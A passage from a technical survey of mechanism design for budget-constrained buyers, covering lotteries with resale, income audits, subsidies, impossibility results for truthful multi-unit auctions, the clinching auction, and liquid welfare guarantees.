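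The planner could also sell the good at a market price and return the proceeds to everyone in equal shares. In the example, a price of p would give each person p/4, so anyone with a budget of at least ¾p could pay. The market again clears at 0.566. The two schemes match only because budgets are uniformly distributed. Let G(x) be the share of people with budgets of at most x, and S the supply per person. Among people who value the good at more than the price r, the free lottery excludes a share (1 − S)·G(r) and the cash scheme excludes G((1 − S)·r). The lottery excludes fewer of them and does better if small budgets are more common than large ones, while the cash scheme does better if large budgets are more common.

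### People who enter only to resell

Suppose the free lottery is also open to outsiders who have no use for the good, one for each person in the example. Each entrant's chance of winning falls from a quarter to an eighth, and outsiders who win sell to whoever can pay. The average valuation of the final owners falls from 0.783 to 0.766. With nine outsiders per person, it falls to 0.753, which eliminates nearly all of the gain over the market.

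Che and colleagues prove that with unrestricted resale and enough outsiders, even the best mechanism does no better than the market. The planner cannot pay so many outsiders to stay away without running a deficit, and cannot tell them apart from the poor people the lottery is meant to reach. The US communications regulator received nearly 400,000 applications when it assigned cellular telephone licences by lottery, at first without an application fee.

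People with low valuations inside the population also enter to resell, but the planner can afford to buy them off. Che and colleagues work out the best mechanism for two valuations and two budgets. They assume that people pay only on winning and that the planner cannot run a deficit. Suppose the valuation is 1 or 2, the budget is 0.4 or at least 2, the four combinations are equally likely, and there is one unit for every two people. Ideally everyone who values the good at 2 would get it. In the market the price is 1, only the rich buy, and the average valuation of the buyers is 1.5. A lottery at a price of 0.4 followed by resale raises it to 1.75. The best mechanism raises it to 1.94, with these terms:

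- Rich people with a valuation of 2 get the good for certain and pay 0.59.
- Poor people with a valuation of 2 get an 88 per cent chance and pay 0.4 on winning.
- People with a valuation of 1 receive 0.47 in cash on average and have a 6 per cent chance of getting the good.

An agent with a valuation of 1 could take the terms meant for poor agents with high valuations and get a surplus of 0.53. Agents with a valuation of 1 must therefore be paid the same amount to leave the good to others. The money comes from rich agents, who will pay more than 0.4 only if taking the cheaper offer means they might not get the good.

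The planner can produce this outcome with a lottery at a price of 0.4, a payment of 0.53 to anyone who does not enter, and a tax of 1 on resale. The resale price is 2, so a seller keeps 1 after tax. About 87 per cent of people with the low valuation take the cash. The discount reaches poor people who value the good highly, and the cash goes mostly to people who would otherwise compete with them in the lottery. For continuous valuations and budgets, Che and colleagues prove that the best mechanism also combines cash for some people with lotteries for others, but they do not find its exact form.

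A ban on early resale can deter unlimited outsiders, which payments for staying out cannot do. Suppose the good yields its value evenly over its life and winners in the two-valuation example may not sell until 60 per cent of that life is over. The remaining life is worth 0.4 to someone with a valuation of 1, so the resale price is 0.4, the same as the lottery price, and outsiders gain nothing by entering. The average valuation is 1.5 before resale opens and 1.75 afterwards, or 1.6 over the whole life. This is better than the market, but delaying resale gives up more than half of the gain.

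### One price and an equal transfer

The planner's problem is simpler if people can use any amount of the good and value every unit equally. Richter (2019), in *Mechanism Design With Budget Constraints and a Population of Agents*, solves this case for a seller who wants revenue and a planner who wants surplus. Both should charge everybody the same price per unit and let people buy as much as they can afford. The planner should also give everybody the same amount of cash.

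Everyone with a valuation above the price p spends all of their money, and nobody else buys. Let E[b] be the average budget, S the supply per person and F the distribution of valuations. The seller's price satisfies

S·p = (1 − F(p))·E[b].

The planner returns all of the proceeds, S·p per person, so buyers have more to spend. The price is then higher and satisfies

S·p·F(p) = (1 − F(p))·E[b].

In Richter's example, there is one unit per person, and valuations and budgets are uniform between 0 and 1. The seller charges ⅓ per unit and earns ⅓ per person, and the average unit goes to someone who values it at ⅔. The planner charges ½ per unit and gives everyone ½ in cash, which raises that average value to ¾. Giving everyone one free unit and letting them trade at a price of ½ would have the same result.

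Richter shows that at any given budget, the planner does best with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer priced at the whole budget. The planner must then divide the supply between budget levels. The gain from moving a little supply to a group depends on the unit price the group faces, not on its budget, and is larger where the price is higher. If people with one budget pay ⅓ per unit and people with another pay ½, moving supply from the first group to the second therefore raises both revenue and surplus until the prices are equal. The proof assumes that Myerson's virtual valuation rises with the valuation, that the density of valuations never increases, and that budgets and valuations are independent.

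The transfer is equal because the planner cannot see anyone's budget or valuation. People with valuations below ½ keep the money and don't buy the good. Nobody in the example prefers the seller's rule, but a very rich person could. Someone with a valuation of 1 and a budget of 2 would buy six units at ⅓ but only five at ½, even with the transfer. If the planner can produce more of the good at a constant cost, Richter finds that transfers disappear, because the planner charges that cost and has no profit to share out.

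The richest buyers in the example buy three units each, which would be unrealistic for flats or school places. When nobody can use more than one unit, Richter's rules are still optimal if the richest buyer would buy no more than one. With valuations uniform between 0 and 1 and budgets uniform between 0 and 0.2, this condition holds for a supply of up to 0.4 units per person for the seller and about 0.46 for the planner. Above those levels, a single unit price is no longer optimal.

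### Auditing people who say they are poor

A planner who can see budgets can do much better. In the example with two valuations and two budgets, the planner could open the lottery only to poor people and allow resale. There are enough units for all of them. Those with a valuation of 1 would sell to rich people with a valuation of 2, so every unit would reach someone who values it at 2. Che and colleagues find that even an imperfect indicator of wealth can help, because fewer rich people can then take terms meant for the poor.

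Governments usually have to pay to find out who is poor. *Mechanism design with financially constrained agents and costly verification* (Li, 2021) models a planner who asks people for their budgets, can check any report at a cost, and can fine anyone who lied. Unlike a cash bond, an audit can catch people who understate their budgets. In the model, each person has one of two possible budgets and needs at most one unit, and the planner pays for audits out of its own funds.

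People who report the low budget get more cash, a lower price and a higher resale tax. Only they face audits, since no one gains by pretending to be rich. In one of Li's numerical examples, valuations are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, supply is 0.4 units per person, half of people have a budget of 0.2, and the rest can pay any price up to their valuation. If the fine is 1 and an audit costs 0.05, solving Li's conditions gives the following scheme.

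| | Reports a budget of 0.2 | Reports a high budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from the planner | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Price of the good | 0.574 | 0.626 |
| Tax on resale | 0.052 | 0 |
| Chance of an audit at the start | 28% | 0 |
| Extra chance of an audit for those who keep the good | 5% | 0 |

A poor person can just afford the good, because 0.2 and 0.374 add up to its price of 0.574. A rich person gains nothing by claiming to be poor. The lie brings 0.285 more in cash, but the first audit carries an expected fine of the same amount. The lie also lets the rich person buy the good for 0.052 less. The second audit offsets this saving if the buyer keeps the good, and a tax takes it back if the buyer resells at the going price of 0.626.

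Li's resale tax depends on the budget a buyer reports, because buyers who report low budgets pay a lower price and so have more reason to buy and resell. When the best scheme involves a lottery, poor entrants likewise pay less for a ticket, and the tax is set so that entrants who plan to sell the prize would on average earn back only the price of the ticket.

Without audits, the planner does best here by giving everybody 0.219 in cash and offering a choice between a 78 per cent chance of the good for 0.419 and the good with certainty for 0.556, a price only the rich can afford. The recipients' average valuation is 0.774 without audits and 0.799 with them, almost the 0.8 possible without budget limits. But the audits cost 0.019 per unit assigned, so the net gain is small.

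Li finds that as audits become more expensive, the planner reduces the extra cash given to the poor and at first relies more on giving them a lower price. Extra cash tempts every rich person to lie, while a lower price tempts only those who want the good. Li concludes that countries where checking incomes is difficult should rely more on discounts and less on cash. Singapore's public housing programme partly resembles this scheme. Buyers who receive a housing grant must live in the flat for at least five years before reselling, while buyers without a grant face a shorter wait or none. The rule could have other purposes, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the programme exists for the reasons in the model.

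### Do subsidies raise welfare?

Pai and Vohra reach the opposite conclusion in the abstract of their 2011 draft, where they call subsidies for bidders with low budgets undesirable for both social welfare and revenue. Maskin had found that when a few bidders with a publicly known budget compete for one good, the constrained-efficient auction is an all-pay auction without a reserve price.

Pai and Vohra are right that Maskin's solution needs an extra condition, that the density of valuations never increases. This condition is unnecessary for revenue but matters for surplus. If few bidders have low valuations, giving them a better chance of winning to loosen the budget constraint reduces surplus very little. In Pai and Vohra's example, two bidders have a budget of ½ and valuations between 0 and 1 with F(v) = v². Treating all valuations below some small ε alike frees ε³/6 of each bidder's budget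 and reduces surplus by only ε⁵/15 per bidder. The freed money adds about 0.005ε³ in surplus, so the change increases surplus overall when ε is small. Pai and Vohra overstate the gain from the freed money, but their conclusion is correct. The possible improvement is less than one part in ten thousand.

Pai and Vohra's proof does not support their claim about subsidies and welfare. It shows only that a dollar of subsidy brings the seller back less than a dollar, and a planner who wants to maximize surplus does not need to recover the dollar. Their planner's problem counts only valuations and does not require the planner to break even. They rule out lump-sum payments when they calculate what bidders pay. If they allowed these payments, the planner could give bidders enough money to make every budget irrelevant.

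A subsidy can raise surplus even if the auction has to fund it. Take Maskin's example of two buyers with uniform valuations and a known budget of ¼, where the all-pay auction achieves a surplus of 496/768, compared with 512/768 without budgets. Suppose the planner gives each buyer a sum T before the auction and sets T equal to the average payment per buyer. The cutoff c, above which buyers tie, is twice the money each buyer has, 2·(¼ + T), and the average payment is c³/6 + c/2 − c²/2. The two conditions give

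6c² − 2c³ = 3,

so c ≈ 0.832 and T ≈ 0.166. The subsidy raises the cutoff from ½ to 0.832 and surplus to about 511.4/768. An equal payment to everybody is also possible when budgets are private, because nobody has to prove anything to receive it.

With two buyers, the planner pays out 0.33 in advance and collects between 0 and 0.83, so it risks a deficit and its budget balances only on average. In a large population, the budget balances exactly. The best scheme is a single unit price if people can use any amount of the good, but it may need lotteries if they cannot.

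Richter's results show that neither a large population nor a divisible good decides whether a subsidy is worthwhile. Under both assumptions, a seller who maximizes revenue pays no transfer, while a planner who maximizes surplus returns all the revenue to the buyers. The difference comes from the objective, together with the rule that the sale must fund the transfer. A planner who values both revenue and surplus charges a price between theirs. Che and colleagues likewise expect cash subsidies to appear in Pai and Vohra's setting if the designer maximizes welfare subject to a revenue target. In Maskin's example, the subsidy costs the seller all of the expected revenue, 0.29, and raises surplus by only 0.02. It is therefore worthwhile only if money is worth little more in the seller's hands than in the buyers'.

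## Impossibility proofs: truthful reports and efficient sale of several units

Most of the auctions described so far require the auctioneer to know the distribution of types, and most make honesty a bidder's best choice only on average. An auctioneer without that knowledge would want honesty to be best whatever the other bidders report, and every outcome to be efficient. A simple auction achieves both when one unit is for sale, but no auction with fixed rules can when there are two or more units and budgets are private.

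### Why total valuation is the wrong test

Without budgets, an efficient auction maximizes the winners' total valuation. When bidders have budgets, no truthful auction can come close to that maximum in every case, even if the auctioneer knows the budgets. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (Dobzinski and Paes Leme, 2013) gives the argument for a divisible good and n bidders who each have a budget of 1, starting from the assumption that an auction always achieves at least a fraction 1/α of the highest possible total.

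1. If one bidder's valuation is vastly higher than the others', that bidder must get a share of at least about 1/α, because the others cannot contribute enough to the total.
2. A bidder with a merely high valuation v could report the vast one. The lie costs at most 1, the whole budget, so it pays unless the honest bidder already gets a share of at least 1/α − 1/v.
3. If all n valuations are high, every bidder must therefore get about 1/α. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so α is at least n.

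An auctioneer who ignores the bids and gives the good to one of the n bidders at random achieves a fraction 1/n on average. By this measure, no truthful auction has a better guarantee than giving the good away at random.

Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2012), in *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits*, ask only for Pareto optimality, which means that no other outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off, counting the auctioneer's revenue. They show that this amounts to a resale test. An outcome passes if the auctioneer sells every unit and no winner could resell a unit at a profit. In symbols, if bidder i holds a unit and bidder j has a higher valuation, then j's remaining money must be less than i's valuation:

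b_j − p_j < v_i.

For a divisible good, every bidder who values it more than some winner must have spent their whole budget.

Without budget limits, only the outcomes with the highest total valuation are Pareto optimal. With budget limits, many outcomes are, including some that a planner would dislike. In the earlier example, the market outcome at a price of ½ is Pareto optimal even though a person with a valuation of 0.95 and a budget of 0.4 goes without, because no owner would sell for 0.4. The impossibility result is striking because it assumes such a weak efficiency requirement.

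### One unit is easy

To sell a single unit, the auctioneer can run a second-price auction in which each bidder's bid is the lower of their valuation and budget, min(v, b). Suppose one bidder has a valuation of 10 and a budget of 5, and another has a valuation and a budget of 6. Their bids are 5 and 6, so the second bidder wins and pays 5. The first bidder values the unit more but cannot afford the 6 needed to buy it from the winner.

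The auction is truthful because a bidder's report does not affect the price, which is the highest bid among the others. If that price is below min(v, b), the bidder wants to win and can pay. If it is above, the bidder either cannot pay or does not want to. Using min(v, b) in place of the valuation can reduce the seller's revenue, but the outcome is still Pareto-optimal.

Exact ties are an exception. If two bidders each have a valuation of 10 and a budget of 5, the one who loses the tie-break could claim a budget of 6, win, and still pay 5. To avoid this problem, Lu and Xiao (2014), in *Improved Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets*, charge the winner slightly more than the second-highest bid and leave the good unsold when the top two bids are very close.

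The result also depends on selling the unit whole. In the first example, the auctioneer could sell the first bidder a 55 per cent chance of winning for 5, and the second bidder the other 45 per cent for 1.7. Revenue would rise from 5 to 6.7, the first bidder would gain 0.5 on average, and the second would keep an average surplus of 1. If the auctioneer can sell chances of winning, the unit is in effect divisible, and the same difficulties arise as with several units.

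### The clinching auction with budgets

With several units, an auctioneer could raise the price until demand equals supply and charge everyone the final price. Bidders would then have a reason to understate their demand, since asking for fewer units ends the auction at a lower price. Lawrence Ausubel's clinching auction removes this incentive by letting bidders buy units at different prices as the auction goes on. Dobzinski and colleagues adapt it to bidders with budgets:

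1. The price per unit, p, starts at zero and rises. Each bidder with a valuation above p demands as many units as their remaining money can buy, which is their remaining budget divided by p, rounded down. Everyone else demands nothing.
2. When the other bidders' total demand falls below the number of unsold units, a bidder clinches the difference, buying those units at the current price.
3. The auctioneer deducts the cost from that bidder's budget and recalculates their demand.
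4. When total demand no longer exceeds supply, the bidders still in the auction get the units they demand at the current price. If any units are left, they go to bidders whose demand fell at exactly that price, and bidders who could just afford another unit come before those whose valuation equals the price.

Dobzinski and colleagues illustrate this with three units and three bidders. Bidders 1 and 2 value each unit at far more than 1 and have budgets of 1 and 1.9. Bidder 3 values each unit at 1 and has a budget of 1.

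| Price | What changes | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Everyone demands at least two units, so nobody clinches | 3 |
| 0.5 | Bidders 1 and 3 now want only one unit each; bidder 2 clinches one and has 1.4 left | 2 |
| 0.7 | Bidder 2's demand falls from two units to one, but any two bidders still want both units | 2 |
| 1 | Bidder 3 drops out; bidders 1 and 2 buy one unit each | 0 |

Bidder 2 gets two units for 1.5 and bidder 1 gets one unit for 1. Giving bidder 2's second unit to bidder 3 would fail the resale test, because bidder 2 would have 1.4 left and could buy the unit back for slightly more than 1.

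If budgets are public, a bidder can lie only about their valuation, which in this auction just determines when they drop out. A bidder who drops out too early misses units worth more to them than the price, and one who stays too long buys units worth less to them than the price. Reporting the true valuation is therefore best whatever the others do. The outcome is Pareto optimal because, when a bidder clinches a unit before the end, the others' demand exactly equals the number of units left, and they go on to buy all of them. None of them then has enough money left for another unit at the price of the clinched unit, and the bidder who clinched it values it at more than that price.

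### A proof with two units

Dobzinski and colleagues prove that when two bidders have public budgets, the clinching auction is essentially the only deterministic auction that is truthful and always Pareto optimal. The theorem assumes that no bidder pays more than their units are worth to them and that the auctioneer does not pay out more than it collects. It excludes ties between valuations and a few special combinations of budgets. The impossibility result for private budgets follows from this uniqueness.

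Take two units and two bidders with valuations of 10 and 12 per unit. Bidder 1 has a budget of 1 and bidder 2 a budget of 1.4. This is what happens in the clinching auction if bidder 1 is honest, and if bidder 1 claims to have 1.1:

| | Reports 1 | Reports 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price at which bidder 2 clinches the first unit | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Bidder 2's remaining budget | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Price that bidder 1 pays for the second unit | 0.90 | 0.85 |
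| Revenue | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Bidder 1 gets one unit either way, but the lie lowers the price by 0.05, so the clinching auction is not truthful when budgets are private. To rule out all other deterministic auctions, suppose first that the budgets of 1 and 1.4 are public, and take any auction that meets the conditions.

1. If one bidder values a unit at less than 0.5 and the other values it more, the other must get both units. Otherwise, when both valuations are below 0.5, the keener bidder would have enough money left to buy the rival's unit. Truthfulness then requires that a higher valuation not reduce the number of units a bidder gets.
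2. If both valuations are above 0.5, no unit sells for less than 0.5. If one did, a bidder with a valuation slightly below 0.5, who gets nothing by step 1, would claim a higher valuation to get that price.
3. Bidder 2 gets at least one unit. If bidder 1 got both, they would cost at least 1, bidder 1's whole budget. Bidder 1 would then also want both at a valuation of 0.6, and truthfulness means getting them. But bidder 2 would have 1.4 unspent and would buy a unit. If bidder 2 gets exactly one unit, it costs 0.5, because bidder 2 must get it for the same price at any valuation just above 0.5.
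4. Bidder 2 does not get both units. The pair could cost at most 1.4, so the second unit would add at most 0.9 to the price. Bidder 2 would then also buy both at a valuation of 0.95, and bidder 1, with 1 unspent, would buy one of them.
5. Bidder 1 therefore gets one unit, and pays 0.9 for it. With a valuation below 0.9, bidder 1 could not keep the unit, because bidder 2 would have 0.9 left and would buy it. With a valuation above 0.9, bidder 1 gets it. The only price that makes honesty best on both sides of this line is 0.9.

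If bidder 1's public budget were 1.1, the same steps would give a price of 0.85. An auction that is truthful with private budgets must also be truthful for each pair of public budgets, so it would have to charge each of these prices at the corresponding budget. But then bidder 1 with a budget of 1 would report 1.1, so no such auction exists.

Dobzinski and colleagues extend the result to any number of units above one by induction. They remove the richer bidder's first unit and its price, then apply the argument to what remains. For more than two bidders, they add bidders with no money and no interest in the units. The proof rules out every deterministic auction with these properties.

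Bidder 1 gains from the lie because it uses up more of bidder 2's budget. With a claimed budget of 1.1, bidder 1 keeps demanding two units until the price reaches 0.55, so bidder 2 pays more for the first unit and runs out of money sooner when bidding for the second. Without budget limits, the price of an earlier unit would not affect what a bidder is willing to pay for the next one.

The proof works only for a good that comes in whole units. For a divisible good, Dobzinski and colleagues prove a similar result for auctions that treat the bidders symmetrically. Suppose two bidders value the whole good at 2 and 2.1 and have budgets of 1 and 1.9.

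- If both budgets were 1, the only possible auction would give bidder 2 five eighths of the good for 1, a surplus of 0.31. Bidder 2 could claim a budget of 1, so honesty must give at least that much.
- If bidder 2 got less than the whole good, Pareto optimality would require them to spend all 1.9, which leaves a surplus of less than 0.2. Bidder 2 must therefore get everything.
- Bidder 1 then gets nothing, but could claim a budget of 1.9 and get 4.9 per cent of the good, worth 0.0975, for 0.095.

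### How often and how badly

The theorem shows that every such auction has at least one case in which someone gains by lying, but not how common these cases are or how much damage the lies do. In the two-unit example, bidder 1's lie shifts 0.05 from bidder 2 to bidder 1 without changing revenue or who gets the units. Bidder 1 can gain at most 0.20, by claiming 1.4 or slightly more, and this requires knowing bidder 2's budget. In the divisible example, the gain from the last lie is 0.0025.

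The clinching auction stays efficient when bidders overstate their budgets, as long as they report their valuations honestly and nobody ends up owing more than they have. The outcome passes the resale test for the reported budgets. It also passes for the true budgets, because bidders who overstated theirs have less money left than the auctioneer believes. The harm comes when a bidder cannot pay, or understates their valuation to avoid that risk.

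The theorem also requires the auction to work for every valuation. If the auctioneer knows that all valuations are high relative to the budgets, Dobzinski and colleagues show that a simple rule works for a divisible good. The auctioneer charges each bidder their reported budget and gives them a share in proportion to it. With budgets of 1 and 1.4, this rule is truthful and Pareto optimal if the bidders value the whole good at no less than 4.1 and 5.8, respectively. Bidders cannot overstate their budgets because they cannot pay more than they have, and understating loses them more value through a smaller share than it saves in payment. The impossibility proof does not apply because it relies on bidders who might value a unit at only slightly more than 0.5.

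### Charging the full budget with some probability

The theorem covers only deterministic auctions. Bhattacharya, Conitzer and colleagues (2009), in *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions*, avoid the impossibility by using random payments. They first prove that in the clinching auction for a divisible good, a bidder can gain from misreporting a budget only by overstating it, so a cash bond would be enough to make the auction truthful.

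An auctioneer who cannot ask for a bond can use the random charge that simplified the search for revenue-maximizing auctions. A bidder who owes P pays their whole reported budget B with probability P/B and otherwise pays nothing. In the last lie above, bidder 1 would then have a 5 per cent chance of being billed 1.9, which they cannot pay.

Random payments relax the requirements on truthfulness and participation, which now hold only on average over the auctioneer's draw. If bidders value the whole good at 2 and 2.1 and both have a budget of 1, the first bidder gets three eighths of the good, worth 0.75, and owes 0.5. Half of the time this bidder pays 1 and loses 0.25, and otherwise they pay nothing. The randomness affects at most one bidder, because Pareto optimality requires all winners with higher valuations to spend their whole budgets anyway. The outcome passes the resale test whatever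 the draw.

The scheme assumes that paying more than the budget is infinitely bad for a bidder. If bidders could borrow the difference at a cost, they might accept a small risk of a large bill. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore suggest asking for proof of funds when budgets are soft.

When units are indivisible, a bidder can also gain by understating their budget. In their example, four units are for sale to three bidders who value each unit at 3 and have budgets of 6, 5 and 4. If all report honestly, the richer two each clinch a unit at a price of 2, and the poorest can buy only when the price reaches 3, which leaves no surplus. If the poorest bidder claims a budget of 3, the richest clinches a unit at 1.67 and the middle bidder clinches one at 2.17. The middle bidder then has 2.83 left instead of 3, and drops out when the price reaches 2.83, so the poorest bidder gets a unit at that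 price. The poorest bidder again gains by making a rival spend more. To avoid this, the auctioneer can run the divisible version and give all the units to one bidder, chosen at random with probabilities equal to the bidders' shares.

### Asking less of the bidders' reasoning

A dominant strategy has to be best even against reports that no sensible bidder would make. Baisa (2018), in *An Efficient Auction for Budget Constrained Bidders with Multi-dimensional Types*, weakens this requirement for the clinching auction with a divisible good. The argument has two rounds:

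1. A bidder can rule out some reports without knowing anything about the others. Overstating the valuation is never better than reporting it honestly, and understating the budget is never better than honesty. The only lie left is to overstate the budget, possibly while understating the valuation.
2. Each bidder assumes that the others have ruled out the same reports and considers every combination of rivals' types possible. Any overstated budget then carries some risk of a bill above the true one, so honesty is best.

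In Baisa's example, a bidder can gain slightly by overstating their budget but risks owing more than they have. Bidder 1 has a valuation of 0.75 and a budget of 2/3, and bidder 2 has a valuation of 1 and a budget of ½. By claiming a budget of 0.75, bidder 1 increases their share of the good from 0.3316 to 0.3333 and their payment from 0.2015 to 0.2027. This raises their surplus by about 0.00003, less than a tenth of one per cent. If bidder 2 instead had a valuation and a budget of 8/11, the same lie would win bidder 1 the whole good for 0.727, which exceeds their budget.

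Unlike the scheme with random charges, this auction never charges honest bidders more than the good is worth to them. It works even if the bidders disagree about the distribution of types and the auctioneer does not know it. But a bidder who knows the rivals' budgets, perhaps from past auctions, can still overstate safely. Baisa shows that the argument also works when overspending has a large but finite cost. The cost required depends on the lie and on how likely the bidder thinks the bad outcome is, so a small, unlikely overrun may not deter anyone.

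### Accepting an outcome that is nearly efficient

Another option is to let bidders lie and limit the consequences. In *A near Pareto optimal auction with budget constraints*, Hafalir, Ravi and Sayedi (2012) propose Vickrey with Budgets, an auction for a divisible good. The auctioneer serves bidders in order of reported valuation, and each spends their whole budget until the good runs out. The last bidder served, the partial winner, may spend only part of theirs. Winners pay the highest loser's valuation per unit until they have spent an amount equal to that loser's budget, then the next loser's valuation, and so on. Before this, the other winners pay the partial winner's valuation per unit until they have spent an amount equal to the partial winner's unspent budget.

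A bidder never gains by understating only their valuation or only their budget. Some overstatements do help, but Hafalir and colleagues prove that, apart from a few lies no sensible bidder would tell, they cannot reduce revenue below what honest reports would yield. In equilibrium, bidders whose valuations are above the one the partial winner reports win and spend their whole budgets, and those with valuations below it lose.

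The partial winner can be in the wrong place, however. In their example, two units of the good are for sale:

| Bidder | Valuation per unit | Budget | Result in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 18 | One unit for 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | Nothing |
| 3 | 8 | 1.89 | One unit for 1.89 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | Nothing |

Bidder 3 claims a valuation of 18 and a budget of 36. Bidder 1 then has to pay 18 per unit and can afford only one. Bidder 3 pays 9 per unit for the first ninth of a unit and 1 per unit for the rest, which uses up exactly the true budget. Bidder 2 could buy an eighth of a unit from bidder 3 for 1, so the outcome is not Pareto optimal, although this trade would add only 0.125 in surplus. With honest reports, bidder 1 would get both units for about 4.54. The lie moves half of the good to bidder 3, who values it less than half as much. This larger loss does not show up in the resale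 test because bidder 1 has no money left to buy that half back.

### Goods that are not identical

In these results, the units are identical, and each additional unit is worth the same to a bidder. Dobzinski and colleagues cite earlier work with truthful and Pareto-optimal auctions for bidders who each want only one item, even when budgets are private. When bidders want several different items, such auctions can be impossible even when budgets are public.

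Fiat, Leonardi and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets*, study bidders who each value all the items in some set equally and care about no others, like advertisers who want only certain keywords. The resale test must then cover chains of trades, in which one bidder passes an item to a second, who passes a different item to a third, and so on. An outcome fails the test if the last bidder in some chain values an item more than the first bidder does and has enough money left to pay the first bidder's valuation. Their extension of the clinching auction to this case works if the auctioneer knows both the budgets and the sets. If bidders can lie about which items they want, no deterministic auction works, even with public budgets.

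*Auctions with Heterogeneous Items and Budget Limits* (Dütting, Henzinger and Starnberger, 2012) adds cases in which items differ in quality. The table combines its results with earlier ones for indivisible items and shows what was known in 2012. "Yes" means that a truthful auction exists that is always Pareto optimal. For randomized auctions, truthfulness and participation hold only on average.

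| What bidders want | Fixed rules, public budgets | Fixed rules, private budgets | Random draws, private budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical units, each worth the same | Yes | No | Yes |
| Identical units, each worth less than the last | No | No | Unknown |
| Items of different quality, with one private number per bidder | No | No | Yes |
| Different items, with a separate private valuation for each | No | No | No |

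The third row covers settings such as several advertising slots on a page, where a bidder's valuation for an item is the item's known quality times the bidder's private number. If the items are divisible and budgets are public, an auction without randomization also exists. In the last row, the impossibility holds even if the auction is randomized or budgets are public. Dütting and colleagues consider a bidder who overstates the valuation of one item while understating that of another, a lie that earlier proofs had not used. An auctioneer could solve the problem of private budgets by requiring a cash bond, but no bond can prove how much a bidder values each item.

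### Liquid welfare as a replacement goal

An outcome is either Pareto optimal or not, so this test cannot tell an auctioneer how far an imperfect auction falls short. Dobzinski and Paes Leme propose a measure that can, called liquid welfare. It counts each bidder's valuation for what they get, but only up to their budget:

liquid welfare = Σ min(v_i·x_i, b_i),

where x_i is bidder i's share of the good. This is the most that a seller who knew everything could collect from bidders for that outcome. The reasoning behind it is that efficiency should depend on the money that bidders have at the time of the auction.

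No truthful auction can maximize liquid welfare exactly for a divisible good. A bidder with a budget of 1 and a valuation of 2 needs half of the good to contribute 1 to liquid welfare, but only a tenth if their valuation is 10. The best allocation may therefore give this bidder less as their valuation rises, while truthfulness requires that they not get less. Dobzinski and Paes Leme use this conflict to show that even with public budgets, no deterministic truthful auction can guarantee more than three quarters of the best liquid welfare. Suppose that two bidders have known budgets of 1 and equally high valuations. One of them gets at most half of the good. If that bidder's valuation falls to 1, truthfulness means they still get at most half, so liquid welfare is at most 1.5, while the best possible is close to 2.

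The second-price auction on min(v, b), which works for one whole unit, does badly here. Suppose one bidder has a valuation of 2 and a budget of 2, and ten others each have a valuation of 1,000 and a budget of 1. The first bidder gets everything, so liquid welfare is 2. If the ten others each got a thousandth of the good and the first bidder got the rest, liquid welfare would be 11.98.

When budgets are public, the clinching auction always achieves at least half of the maximum liquid welfare. This bound is tight. Suppose bidder 1 has a valuation of 1 and no budget limit, and bidder 2 has a valuation of 100 and a budget of 1. The clinching auction gives bidder 2 the whole good, for a liquid welfare of 1. The best allocation gives bidder 2 a hundredth of the good and bidder 1 the rest, for a liquid welfare of 1.99. Dobzinski and Paes Leme find another truthful auction, based on the market-clearing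 price, that has the same guarantee and never does worse than the clinching auction. Lu and Xiao improve the guarantee to 1/1.618, or 62 per cent, by making bidders pay a higher unit price to use up the last part of their budgets, which reduces the shares of bidders with high valuations and small budgets.

Guarantees are weaker when budgets are private. Dobzinski and Paes Leme's auction can fall short of the maximum possible welfare by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of bidders. Lu and Xiao improve this to a constant factor of 34. They split the bidders into two groups at random and use one group's reports to set the price for the other, so nobody's report affects their own price. They combine this with modified second-price auctions to handle cases where a single bidder accounts for most of the possible welfare.

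The guarantee of one thirty-fourth is a lower limit for the worst case, and typical results could be much better. The figure is also low because Lu and Xiao's auction meets a strict standard of truthfulness, choosing at random among auctions that are each truthful. For a divisible good that each bidder values at a constant amount per unit, the clinching auction with random charges allocates the good exactly as the ordinary clinching auction does. Its guarantee is therefore one half even with private budgets, if truthful reporting need only be best on average and nobody can exceed their budget. For several different goods, *A Bridge between Liquid and Social Welfare in Combinatorial Auctions* (2018) lists constant guarantees for large markets.

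An auctioneer can also give up truthfulness and use an ordinary auction. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) calculates the worst liquid welfare in a broad class of equilibria, including patterns that bidding software can settle into as it learns. When bidders compete for several items in simultaneous auctions, the best possible liquid welfare is at most 2.19 times the equilibrium level under first-price rules and at most 3 times under all-pay rules, for wide classes of valuations. These figures are much better than 34, but they assume that bidders have already reached an equilibrium and that the budget limits only their average payment.

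Whether liquid welfare is a good goal depends on what is for sale. Dobzinski and Paes Leme think it reasonable for advertising, where bidders who bring more money make the market healthier. They reject it for hospital beds, because it gives priority to people who can pay. Using liquid welfare can also reverse a planner's ranking of two mechanisms. In the earlier example with one unit for every four people, the average valuation of owners was 0.783 after a free lottery with resale and 0.750 in the market. If each owner's valuation counts only up to their budget, the lottery scores about 0.605 and the market 0.667. The lottery loses its advantage because that came from poor owners with high valuations, who count for little in liquid welfare.

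## Worst-case guarantees: how much simple mechanisms lose

The best menu for one buyer usually contains infinitely many lotteries, and a seller needs the exact distribution of valuations and budgets to compute it. A posted price or a short menu is much easier to use. To measure how much revenue the seller loses by using one, computer scientists use the same kind of ratio that Dobzinski and Paes Leme applied to liquid welfare.

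### How the ratio works

A worst-case guarantee measures how well a class of simple mechanisms, such as single prices, performs across a family of distributions. For each distribution, the best mechanism in the class earns some share of the optimal revenue, and the guarantee is the lowest such share. Many papers quote its inverse, the approximation ratio. A ratio of 4 means that, for every distribution in the family, some mechanism in the class earns at least a quarter of the optimum. A guarantee of zero means that the share can be arbitrarily close to zero.

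The result also depends on whether the mechanisms used for comparison can charge losing bidders. Suppose ten bidders all value a good at 100 and have known budgets of 10. An all-pay auction collects 10 from each bidder and earns 100. If only the winner pays, no auction earns more than 10. An auction that earns 10 is therefore optimal among winner-pays auctions, but it loses 90 per cent of the all-pay revenue. *Bayesian Mechanism Design for Budget-Constrained Agents* gives this example for any number of bidders and adopts the winner-pays standard.

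### A single price

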